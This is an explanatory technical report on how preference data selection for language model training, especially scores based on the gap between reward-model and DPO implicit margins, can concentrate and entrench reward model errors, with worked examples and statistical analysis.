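# How choosing preference data with a model can entrench reward model errors

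## Preference pairs, reward models and data selection

To make a language model's answers more helpful or safer, developers commonly train it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the marked ones. Labelling a large collection of pairs and training on all of it is expensive, so developers often score each pair and keep only those that score highest, which is called preference data selection. Many of these scores draw on a reward model, which rates responses as a substitute for human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and some selection scores tend to be high for pairs the reward model has misjudged. A training set chosen with such a score can therefore contain a larger share of these mistakes than the original collection, and the trained model then reproduces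 them.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, but the pair doesn't show whether they valued the right name, the caution or the extra detail. Lambert, in a book also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred response is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

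To turn such marks into numbers, researchers usually assume that every response y to a prompt x has an unobserved reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies the rating of chess players, gives this chance as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

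Here σ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1.5 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 82%, and a difference of 4 gives it about 98%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward, not absolute levels.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network until the observed labels are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to minimising the average of

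−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. For a reward that is a weighted sum of the response's features, Liu and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The comparison with regression also shows how a reward model can go wrong. Any feature that tends to separate preferred from rejected responses in the data can earn a weight, whether or not people care about that feature. If the better answers in the training data also happen to be the longer ones, length can acquire a reward of its own.

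### From reward to policy and back

The policy is the language model in training. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response, and the usual aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E runs over prompts and over responses that the policy generates. The reference model π_ref is normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

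The older way to pursue this aim is reinforcement learning: the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the separate reward model. It starts from a known result, that the best policy for the objective above is

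π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best policy is the reference model with high-reward responses scaled up and low-reward responses scaled down. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference. DPO therefore takes the loss for fitting a reward model, replaces each reward with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and trains the policy on the pairs directly.

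This replacement quantity is the policy's implicit reward. Even partway through training, it equals, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward function for which the current policy would already be the best. Developers can therefore infer preferences from any policy's probabilities and compare them with a separate reward model's scores.

A preference pair's explicit margin is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Its implicit margin is the same difference computed from the policy's implicit rewards. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that the two margins are equal once the policy is optimal for that reward model. Before then they differ, and the gap is the explicit margin minus the implicit margin.

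Suppose that a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5, and so marks A as preferred. The explicit margin is 1.5. Let β be 0.5, and suppose that the policy gives A twice the probability that the reference model gives it, and B half. With natural logarithms, the implicit rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35, the implicit margin is 0.69 and the gap is 0.81. Now take a policy that has moved the other way, halving the probability of A and doubling that of B. Its implicit margin is −0.69 and the gap is 2.19. (The implicit margin records movement away from the reference model. A policy with a negative margin may still generate A more often than B, if the reference model favoured A strongly enough.)

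Margins with opposite signs are not rare. *Less is More* (2025) compared implicit and explicit margins across a set of preference pairs and found that they were only weakly correlated. Among pairs with large positive implicit margins, the explicit margins varied widely, and some were strongly negative.

DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their label. In each update, a pair's weight is σ applied to the implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. In the example, the weight is one third for the policy that has moved towards A and two thirds for the policy that has moved towards B. The larger weight helps correct the second policy if A really is better. But if the label is wrong because the reward model overrated A, the second policy was right about the pair, and DPO trains it towards the worse response with twice the weight it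 gives the first policy.

### Active learning

Letting a model choose its own training examples is a much older idea than preference training. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes active learning as a response to the common case where unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are slow or expensive to obtain. Usually, a model trained on a few labelled examples picks the ones that look most informative from a large unlabelled pool. An "oracle", such as a human annotator, labels them, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats.

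Letting a classifier choose which examples to label can make it much more accurate for the same number of labels. In a toy problem with 400 points from two overlapping classes, Settles trained one classifier on 30 random points, and it reached an accuracy of 0.7. Another, trained on 30 points chosen because the classifier was least certain about them, reached 0.9. On the more realistic task of telling articles about baseball from articles about hockey, accuracy was 0.810 with 30 chosen labels and 0.730 with 30 random ones.

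Preference data is expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that serious human data collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and considers a contract of about $500,000 small. Many new teams avoid the expense by taking their labels from another language model or from a reward model that someone else has trained. Data selection could save more by reducing how much data is needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat datasets built without active selection while using as little as one sixth of the annotated data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which keeps pairs with small implicit reward margins, matched the performance of training on full datasets with 10% of the pairs.

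A selected set (the pairs that a selection score picks for labelling or training) no longer resembles the pool it came from, and this sampling bias causes its own difficulties. For reward models, the assumption that labels are independent of the selecting model matters more. In the cycle that Settles describes, the oracle that labels the examples is separate from the model that chooses them, so the model's errors affect which examples are labelled but not the labels themselves. Preference training does not always keep the oracle and the model separate.

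### Who supplies the label

*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, separates querying, which decides what to label, from annotation, which supplies the label. In its framework, people, language models or older techniques can perform either step. For preference pairs, the important question is who or what decides which response is preferred, which this report calls the label source. Three arrangements for this are common.

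In one setting, a reward model has labelled every pair before selection begins. Huang and colleagues used existing datasets in which language models had answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, and a reward model called ArmoRM had marked the preferred answers. They ranked the pairs and, in one experiment, trained on the top 40%. Since the labels already exist, selection saves training time and may leave out pairs that would have harmed training.

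Developers can also select pairs first and send only those to the reward model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the policy generate several responses to each prompt. They selected the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins. They then used a reward model, or a language model acting as judge, to label the better response in each pair. The reward model did not affect which pairs were selected, but it would if the selection score used the explicit margin.

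In the remaining arrangement, people label the selected pairs. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a similar selection method for costly labels, typically from human annotators, though GPT-4 stood in for the annotators in their experiments. They also tried the cheaper GPT-3.5, but when it judged the same 50 pairs twice, its judgments agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for GPT-4. In the method of Melikidze and colleagues, which also fits this arrangement, a reward model's estimates and its uncertainty about them determine which two responses to compare, but a separate language model, again in place of human annotators, compares them. The new labels are then used to retrain the reward model.

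The danger is greatest when the reward model both helps to select a pair and labels it, because a single error can get the pair selected and reverse its label. In the earlier example, where the policy has moved towards B, suppose that a careful human judge would put B ahead of A by 1.0, but the reward model puts A ahead by 1.5, an error of 2.5. Without the error, the label would favour B, and the gap between the explicit margin of 1.0 and the implicit margin of 0.69 would be 0.31, so a score that favours large gaps would probably not select the pair. The error raises the gap to 2.19 and reverses the label. If a person had labelled the pair after selection, the error would still have caused it to be selected, but the label would have been correct. A correct label on a pair that the reward model gets badly wrong is valuable because it can help to repair the model.

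Selecting pairs by gap creates this dangerous arrangement by default. Computing the gap requires the explicit margin, the difference between the reward model's two scores, and the sign of that difference shows which response the reward model prefers. Unless developers get labels from another source, the reward model both selects the pairs and labels them. Oh and colleagues selected pairs with the policy alone, which keeps the reward model's errors from affecting which pairs are chosen but leaves them in the labels. Muldrew and colleagues favour pairs with large implicit margins. They argue that a policy can learn a lot from a label that contradicts its confident preference, but this is true only when the label is right.

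Human labels do not fully solve the problem either. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% between annotators, or between annotators and researchers, and warn that different annotators can make the same mistakes. Because reward models commonly learn from human labels, a reward model may well have picked up a bias that its annotators share, and new labels from similar people will tend to confirm it.

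### Random error, systematic error and entrenchment

A wrong label does more harm when other labels are wrong in the same direction. Random errors by the reward model follow no pattern and tend to average out over many pairs. For example, a tired teacher marking a stack of essays will give some a point too many and others a point too few, but the class average will hardly change. But the errors would not average out if someone collected only the essays with surprisingly high marks, because most of those would have a point too many.

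A systematic error is tied to some feature of the responses, so it does not average out. A teacher who gives long essays higher marks regardless of their content makes this kind of error, and marking a thousand more essays will not cancel it. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting and flattery, and warns that they easily pass into the final model. They are hard to keep out because a biased reward model can still label some pairs correctly. In the pair about the South African president, the better answer was also much longer, so a reward model that had learned only to count words would have chosen it.

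A reward model error becomes entrenched when it is harder to notice or remove because later models were trained on it. If the pupils of the teacher who favours long essays become the school's other markers, their second opinions will agree with the teacher's, and the agreement will look like evidence that the marking is sound. Casper and colleagues describe a similar process in preference training. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the policy's responses, features that it underrates disappear, and once the policy no longer generates varied responses, there are few alternatives left to give feedback on. Selecting pairs by gap can also hide the error. As the policy learns from the mislabelled pair in the example, its implicit margin rises from −0.69 towards the reward model's 1.5 and the gap shrinks towards zero. The pair then looks like one that the policy has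 learned, and the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check the label is gone.

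## How the gap between policy and reward model is scored

Many selection scores use only the explicit margin or only the implicit one. Huang and colleagues combined the two in a series of scores, and changed the formula after noticing that one version ranked some of the reward model's mistakes near the top. Their final version filters out some of these mistakes but not others.

### Scores that use one margin

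Developers who select pairs by large explicit margins hope to find ones with an obvious winner, where the label is likely to be right. But the explicit margin doesn't depend on the policy, so this method can select pairs from which the policy has little left to learn. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the prompt includes a passage describing Tabasco as a brand of hot sauce and asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same. One response answers "False" and explains why, while the other is the single digit 1, meaning "True". With both kinds of reward on comparable scales, the explicit margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3, both in favour of the response with the explanation. The policy therefore already separates the responses almost as strongly as the reward model does.

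Selecting by small implicit margins favours pairs that the policy scores almost equally. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested this rule on Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model. After an initial round of DPO, the model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. The researchers selected pairs with the smallest margins, with the largest margins or at random, and a reward model called PairRM labelled them in place of human annotators. Training worked best on the pairs with the smallest margins and worst on those with the largest. When the researchers ranked pairs across the whole collection, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest made the trained model clearly worse. One reason may be that the policy's ranking already matched the label for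 more of the large-margin pairs (61% to 63%) than the small-margin pairs (54% to 55%).

In that experiment the margins had no sign, because the pairs were not yet labelled. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* applies a similar rule to labelled pairs, ranking them by signed implicit margin, lowest first. The paper gives two reasons for favouring small margins: DPO puts more weight on such pairs, and the policy is most uncertain when the margin is zero. Both reasons favour small positive margins over large ones, but as the margin falls below zero, DPO's weight keeps growing while the uncertainty shrinks. At an implicit margin of −5.5, the policy's implicit rewards imply only a 0.4% chance that the response labelled as better is the better one, yet a lowest-first ranking puts that pair ahead of every pair near zero. The paper calls negative margins undesirable,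 but its selection rule has no lower limit to exclude them.

There is some evidence that these pairs do harm. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, meaning how closely a training step on that pair lines up with a step that would reduce the loss on 3,000 validation pairs. They trained two small models on 5,000 pairs, split them into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. The middle third worked best, and the highest-influence third led to overfitting. The lowest-influence third made the models worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, and Zhang and colleagues consider these pairs likely to be noisy or ambiguous.

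They also found that a pair's signed implicit margin tended to rise with its influence, with a correlation of 0.67 for one model. Pairs with very low signed margins were therefore more likely to fall into the harmful third. This need not conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues. In their experiment, a small margin meant that the policy scored the two responses about equally, whereas the lowest signed margins belong to pairs where the policy scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

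### From an ideal distance to the signed gap

To use both margins at once, write e for a pair's explicit margin and i for its implicit margin. If the true human reward were known, the difference in true reward between the two responses, e*, would be the margin that the policy ought to reach. Huang and colleagues start from the policy's distance to that target:

M₁ = |e* − i|.

If M₁ were computed with the true reward margin e*, a high value would always mean that the policy prefers the wrong response, or prefers the right one too strongly or too weakly. But nobody can observe the true reward, so in practice M₁ has to use the reward model's margin e instead.

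The absolute value causes a separate problem. DPO only ever pushes the implicit margin of a training pair upwards. Suppose that the reward model prefers the labelled response by 1.0 and the policy prefers it by 4.0. The distance is 3.0, which suggests a useful pair, but training on it would push the policy's margin even further above the target. Huang and colleagues therefore dropped the absolute value:

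M₊ = e − i.

M₊ is the gap itself. The pair in the example now scores −3.0 and falls towards the bottom of the ranking. Pairs score highly when the policy prefers the labelled response much less strongly than the reward model does, or when it prefers the other response.

With a reward model supplying e, M₊ can put a wrong label near the top. Huang and colleagues found such a case in a dataset of responses from Gemma 2, a language model from Google, with labels from ArmoRM. The prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn* and asks for the name of Zulu soldiers, or for "No answer" if the summary does not give one. One response is "Impis". The other points out that the summary does not give a name and answers "No answer", which is correct. ArmoRM gave "Impis" a reward of 11.2 and the correct response 5.0, so the explicit margin was 6.2 in favour of the wrong answer. The policy's implicit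 rewards were −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the correct response, an implicit margin of −5.5. The score is

M₊ = 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7,

nearly seven times the dataset's average. The policy judged this pair correctly, and its correct judgement almost doubled the score of a wrong label.

### Subtracting the absolute margins

To keep such pairs out, Huang and colleagues replaced M₊ with a score that they call alignment potential:

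M_AP = |e| − |i|.

For the Zulu pair, this gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. A high M_AP requires a strong preference from the reward model and a weak one from the policy, regardless of direction.

When the reward model has supplied the labels, e is never negative, so M_AP and M₊ are equal for every pair on which the policy also favours the response labelled as better. If the policy favours the rejected response, M_AP is lower than M₊ by twice the size of the implicit margin, which is 11.0 for the Zulu pair. The new formula therefore penalises pairs where the policy contradicts the label, and the penalty grows with the strength of the contradiction.

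The table compares the two scores on three real pairs and on a hypothetical one.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | M₊ | M_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco and hot sauce | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sentence game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Zulu soldiers, with an indifferent policy (hypothetical) | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

In the sentence game, a user proposes that they and the model take turns adding sentences, and both responses agree to play in almost the same words. Huang and colleagues describe the policy's preferences on this pair as already well aligned with the data, but the policy slightly favours the response that the reward model rejected. This hardly matters when the replies are nearly identical, but it means that a low M_AP does not prove that the policy has learned the label.

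The penalty also removes useful pairs. Suppose ArmoRM had correctly preferred "No answer" by 6.2 and the policy had favoured "Impis" by 5.5. M_AP would again be 0.7 and the pair would probably not be selected, even though pairs that the policy gets confidently wrong are the most useful for training it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong contradiction can come from a mistake by either model. Selecting by M_AP discards both kinds, because the two margins alone are not enough to tell which model is right.

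The table's last row shows a more serious weakness for entrenchment. The reward model makes the same mistake about the Zulu soldiers, but the policy now has no preference, and M_AP rises from 0.7 to 6.2, nearly five times the dataset's average. For a given explicit margin, M_AP is highest when the implicit margin is zero, so the score favours pairs on which the policy provides no evidence against the label. Even if the policy leaned slightly towards the correct answer, by 1.0, the pair would still score 5.2.

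M_AP can therefore filter out a confident reward model error only where the policy already strongly favors the better response. For example, a reward model might give bulleted lists a large bonus, while the policy is equally likely to write a list or a paragraph. Whenever the list is the worse answer but the bonus outweighs its faults, the reward model confidently mislabels the pair and the policy favors neither response. M_AP then ranks that pair as highly as a correctly labeled one that the policy could learn from.

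### What the implicit margin measures before training

When DPO starts, the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so every implicit reward is zero, and so is every implicit margin. M₊ and M_AP both reduce to the explicit margin, and the policy has no effect on which pairs get selected. To score pairs before training, Huang and colleagues borrow the implicit reward of SimPO, a variant of DPO that does without a reference model:

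β · log π(y | x) / |y|,

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Apart from the factor β, this is the average log-probability per token. The figures for the policy in the table come from this formula.

The substitution changes what the gap means, because the length-normalised reward measures how likely the policy is to produce a response, averaged per token, rather than how far training has moved the policy from the reference model. It also weakens the argument for using the gap. The explicit and implicit margins must match at the optimum when the implicit reward is the log ratio to the actual reference model, but they need not match when it is a per-token average. A policy could therefore still show a gap after learning everything it can from the reward model.

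Style may affect the new measure too. In both the Zulu and the Tabasco pairs, the response with the lower implicit reward is a single word or digit, and the other is at least a full sentence. Two pairs are weak evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Once a model has begun a sentence, it can often predict the next token with near certainty, and these easy tokens raise the average for a long response. A one-word answer has none to offset a surprising token. If this explains part of the implicit margin of −5.5, then the policy's correct verdict on the Zulu question partly reflects a habit of answering in full sentences, which would count against a correct one-word answer.

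Other researchers avoid zero rewards by using a policy that has already had some preference training. Yang and colleagues began with a round of DPO, so that their policy differed from its reference model before they computed any margins. They also tried dividing the implicit rewards by response length, but this didn't help. When they selected the smallest margins, models trained with the length-normalised version won 48% to 49% of comparisons against models trained without it.

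*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* computes its margins using a separate model that has completed preference training, with an earlier version of that model as the reference. It then uses the selected pairs to train a different model. The paper presents this as an advantage because developers can score a dataset once and reuse the selection. But Zhang and colleagues found that a pair can benefit one model and harm another. Margins from the separate model may also be out of date for the model in training, which could already have learned some of the pairs.

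### Setting the scale of the two margins

A reward model's scores have no natural unit, and the implicit margin grows in proportion to β, so subtracting one margin from the other requires choosing how to weight them. As β approaches zero, the implicit margin disappears from M_AP, and the ranking matches an older rule that favors large explicit margins. As β grows very large, the ranking approaches that of another older rule, which favors small implicit margins. Values of β in between combine the two rules.

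To choose a point in this range, Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit part by a weight α:

M_AP = |e| / s_e − α · |i| / s_i,

where s_e and s_i are the standard deviations of |e| and |i|. They considered values of α from 0.25 to 5. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that pair A has a scaled explicit margin of 3 and a scaled implicit margin of 2, while pair B has 1 and 0.1. With α at 0.25, A scores 2.5 and B about 1.0, so A comes first. With α at 2.5, A scores −2 and B 0.75, so B comes first.

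A low α gives the reward model more weight and weakens the protection against its mistakes. If the Zulu pair's implicit margin counted half as much, the pair's M_AP would be about 3.5 instead of 0.7, though the dataset's average would rise too. A high α brings in pairs that the policy can barely separate, even when the reward model can barely do so either. A small random error can reverse the label on such pairs. Huang and colleagues used an α of 2.5 for two of their datasets and 1.0 for another, and they list the need to tune the balance between the margins as a limitation of the method.

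### Results from training on the selected pairs

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on existing datasets of about 60,000 pairs. They kept the top 40%, about 24,000 pairs, and trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on them, mainly with SimPO. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge, comparing a system's answers to open-ended requests with those of a baseline system. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

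Training on pairs selected by M_AP beat training on a random 40% of the pairs on both benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.5 points higher for one model and 6.2 points higher for the other, and the gains on Arena-Hard were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs with large explicit margins or small implicit margins also beat random selection, but by less. M_AP stayed ahead when the labels came from PairRM instead of ArmoRM, and when the researchers trained with DPO instead of SimPO.

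These comparisons left out M₊, so they do not show how much of the gain came from penalising contradictions. Huang and colleagues separately compared the labels that the two scores select. They took the top 10% of pairs by each score, sampled 1,000 of the selected pairs and asked GPT-4 to choose the better response in each. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model notably more often on the pairs selected by M_AP, for both Gemma's and Llama's responses.

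This is good evidence that M₊ collects more wrong labels than M_AP. But the check only compares the two scores with each other, so M_AP could still select more wrong labels than random sampling would. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, as Huang and colleagues note, and the check cannot detect those it shares with ArmoRM. The benchmark results have a similar weakness, since GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval 2. If the reward model and GPT-4 both overrate a style, selecting pairs that teach it could raise both the agreement rate and the win rate.

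The researchers also used M_AP to choose among newly generated pairs. They started with pairs for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had the policy rewrite these prompts into harder or different ones, and generated responses to the new prompts for ArmoRM to label. They then added the 10,000 new pairs with the highest M_AP to the training data. For comparison, they added pairs for another 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the win rates on Arena-Hard after one round, including one for a version that selected the new pairs by explicit margin alone.

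| Added pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UltraFeedback | 35.0% | 28.5% | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| New, by explicit margin | 31.4% | 32.6% | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| New, by M_AP | 35.4% | 34.6% | 56.6% | 60.9% |

With SimPO, training on the new pairs improved both models considerably, but selecting pairs by the explicit margin alone produced most of the same improvement. The rewritten prompts may therefore have contributed more than the policy's part of the score. With DPO, training on pairs selected by M_AP gave barely better results on this benchmark than training on ordinary pairs. M_AP's clearest advantage over the explicit margin was with Llama, by 4.0 points with DPO and 2.0 with SimPO. In a larger test, Gemma scored higher when trained on 30,000 pairs selected by M_AP than on the full set of about 60,000 ordinary pairs, by 2.3 points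 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard.

### Faster learning and its target

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train on large gaps. They consider a simplified setting in which each prompt has a fixed list of possible responses and the policy has a separate parameter for each one. The policy's error is the root mean square of M₁ over all pairs, and training should reduce it to some fraction ε of its starting value. One procedure trains on pairs drawn uniformly at random and needs T_u steps on average. Another always trains on the pair with the largest M₁ and needs T_adv steps. Theorem 3.1 states that, with the best learning rate at every step,

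T_adv(ε) < 0.5 · T_u(ε).

In the proof, the gap for each response is its implicit reward minus its actual reward. The policy is optimal when this gap is the same for all responses to a prompt. At the best learning rate, a training step on two responses replaces both gaps with their average. Training on the responses with the largest and smallest gaps therefore evens out the gaps faster than training on two chosen at random.

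With n responses to a single prompt, a random step multiplies the variance of these numbers by 1 − 1/n on average, while a step on the largest gap multiplies it by at most 1 − 2/n. For ten responses, reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 87 random steps but no more than about 41 steps on the largest gaps. In simulations with ten responses, random sampling needed about six times as many steps as choosing the largest gap, a bigger difference than the theorem guarantees.

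The theorem is about M₁, but Huang and colleagues use M_AP in their experiments, and the two can rank the same pair very differently. With ArmoRM's rewards, M₁ for the Zulu pair is 11.7, so the procedure in the theorem would train on it early, while M_AP ranks it below average. The procedure in the theorem also recomputes the gaps after every step, whereas in the experiments on existing datasets, Huang and colleagues scored all the pairs once, before training.

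A more important limit is that the proof works for any reward function, right or wrong. The reward in M₁ is whatever the developers supply, and the optimum is the policy that fits it. If that reward comes from a faulty reward model, the faults are part of the target, so choosing the largest gaps would also bring the policy to a wrong target in less than half the steps. This is an inference from the proof, and Huang and colleagues do not draw it. In the extreme case, where a policy already matches human judgement perfectly, the only gaps left are the reward model's errors, and the procedure would train on the largest of them first.

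## Why a large gap often marks a reward model error

When a fairly good policy disagrees with the reward model, the reward model is much more likely than usual to be wrong. If the policy's judgement were perfect, every gap between the two margins would be a reward model error. Because real policies also make mistakes, how much more likely an error is depends on how accurate the policy is and whether the two models make the same mistakes. The worked numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

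### Counting disagreements

Suppose that a reward model ranks 850 of 1,000 pairs correctly, the policy ranks 800 correctly, and their errors are independent. Of the 850 pairs the reward model gets right, the policy gets 20% wrong, which is 170. Of the 150 the reward model gets wrong, the policy gets 80% right, which is 120. The two models therefore disagree on 290 pairs, and the reward model is wrong on 120 of them, or 41%. Its error rate is 15% across all 1,000 pairs and only 4% on the 710 where the models agree.

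If the policy improves until it ranks 95% of the pairs correctly, the models disagree on 185 pairs on average, and the reward model is wrong on 142.5 of these, or 77%. Developers who trained only on these disagreements would be using mostly wrong labels from the reward model to correct a policy that is 95% accurate.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds. If p is the policy's accuracy and the errors are independent, then

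odds that the reward model is wrong, given a disagreement = odds that it is wrong overall × p / (1 − p).

When a policy that is right 80% of the time disagrees with the reward model, the odds that the reward model is wrong become 4 times as high. If the policy is right 95% of the time, they become 19 times as high. Disagreement with a policy that guesses at random leaves the odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence about the reward model. When the policy and the reward model are equally accurate, the reward model is wrong in exactly half of their disagreements, however high that accuracy is.

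### Why the true margin cancels

Selection scores also depend on how far apart the margins are. Let t be a pair's true margin, q the reward model's error and u the policy's error, all on the same scale. Then

explicit margin = t + q,
implicit margin = t + u,
gap = (t + q) − (t + u) = q − u.

The true margin cancels, so the gap contains only the two models' errors. A pair with an obvious winner is therefore no more likely to have a large gap than a pair of nearly equal responses. The gap is large when the reward model overrates the first response, the policy underrates it, or both.

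The next step is to work out how much of a gap comes from the reward model. If q and u are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions, the expected reward model error in a pair with gap s is

s · var(q) / (var(q) + var(u)),

where the variance, var, measures how widely each error spreads. With both variances equal to 1, half of any gap comes from the reward model. The top 10% of gaps then average about 2.48, and the mean reward model error in those pairs is about 1.24. Across the whole collection the mean error is zero, but in the selected set the random errors no longer average out.

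This calculation assumes that the two responses are in random order, so every margin is as likely to be negative as positive. In practice, developers usually list the reward model's preferred response first. The order then depends partly on the true margin, so the true margin no longer cancels completely. Suppose true margins have a standard deviation of 2 and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then mislabels about 15% of all pairs, but about 32% of the tenth with the largest signed gaps (M₊). This 32% is lower than the 41% in the counting example because some large gaps come from pairs where both models favour the same response, but one favours it much more strongly than the other.

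As the policy improves, more of each large gap comes from reward model error. If responses are randomly ordered and the distribution of reward model errors stays the same, the mean reward model error in the top 10% of gaps rises from about 0.8 to about 1.6 when the standard deviation of the policy's error falls from 2 to 0.5.

The true margin also cancels only if the policy has learned it at its full size. If the implicit margin is only t/2 + u, half of the true margin stays in the gap. With the same standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, the expected share of the gap that comes from the reward model's error falls from a half to a third. At the start of DPO, the whole true margin is still in the gap. Large gaps are therefore a better sign early in training than later that the policy has something to learn.

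### Selecting by the explicit margin instead

Selecting by the explicit margin alone has a different effect, because the true margin no longer cancels. If the pairs are again randomly ordered, and the standard deviation is 2 for the true margin and 1 for the reward model's error, the 10% of pairs with the largest explicit margins have a mean true margin of about 3.1 and a mean error of about 0.8. The reward model overstates these margins by about a quarter on average, but it prefers the wrong response in fewer than 1% of the pairs. DPO uses only which response is preferred, so the overstatement by itself does little harm.

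*Less is More* similarly concludes that when a margin is large, error is unlikely to have reversed the preference but tends to have exaggerated its strength. The paper treats this exaggeration as useful because noisy labels make a fitted reward model underestimate the strength of preferences, and exaggerated margins counteract this. It also compares two reward models with similar scores on a standard benchmark. Some of the pairs with the largest margins under one model were ambiguous under the other, as one would expect if part of each large margin is an error specific to one model.

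Large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. ArmoRM preferred a wrong answer about Zulu soldiers by a margin of 6.2, not far below the 6.9 by which it preferred a correct answer about Tabasco, so a large explicit margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer is right. The sizes of margins are hard to trust partly because reward models usually learn from labels that record only which response won. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead trained reward models on graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and had them learn the boundaries between the grades. On new pairs, the models' predictions fell within one grade of the human label about 85% of the time.

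M_AP falls between these two kinds of selection. Suppose the explicit margin is 3, with the same standard deviations as before. Without any information from the policy, the expected reward model error is 0.6 and the chance of a wrong label is about 0.4%. If the policy is indifferent between the responses, the expected error rises to about 1.7 and the chance of a wrong label to about 2.3%, because a reasonably accurate policy would probably not be indifferent if the true margin were 3. If the policy's margin is −3, the label is as likely to be wrong as right. M₊ ranks this last pair highest, while M_AP ranks it far below the pair on which the policy is indifferent. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels that M_AP selected. But M_AP still favours pairs whose explicit margins are mostly error, even if their labels are usually correct.

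### How reliable the policy's disagreement is

All of these calculations depend on the policy's accuracy as much as the reward model's. Reward model accuracy can be low. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models adapt to what a user asks for. For each task, they collected four responses in different styles and wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers called for a longer, casual one. The best reward model ranked only 70% of the pairs of responses correctly.

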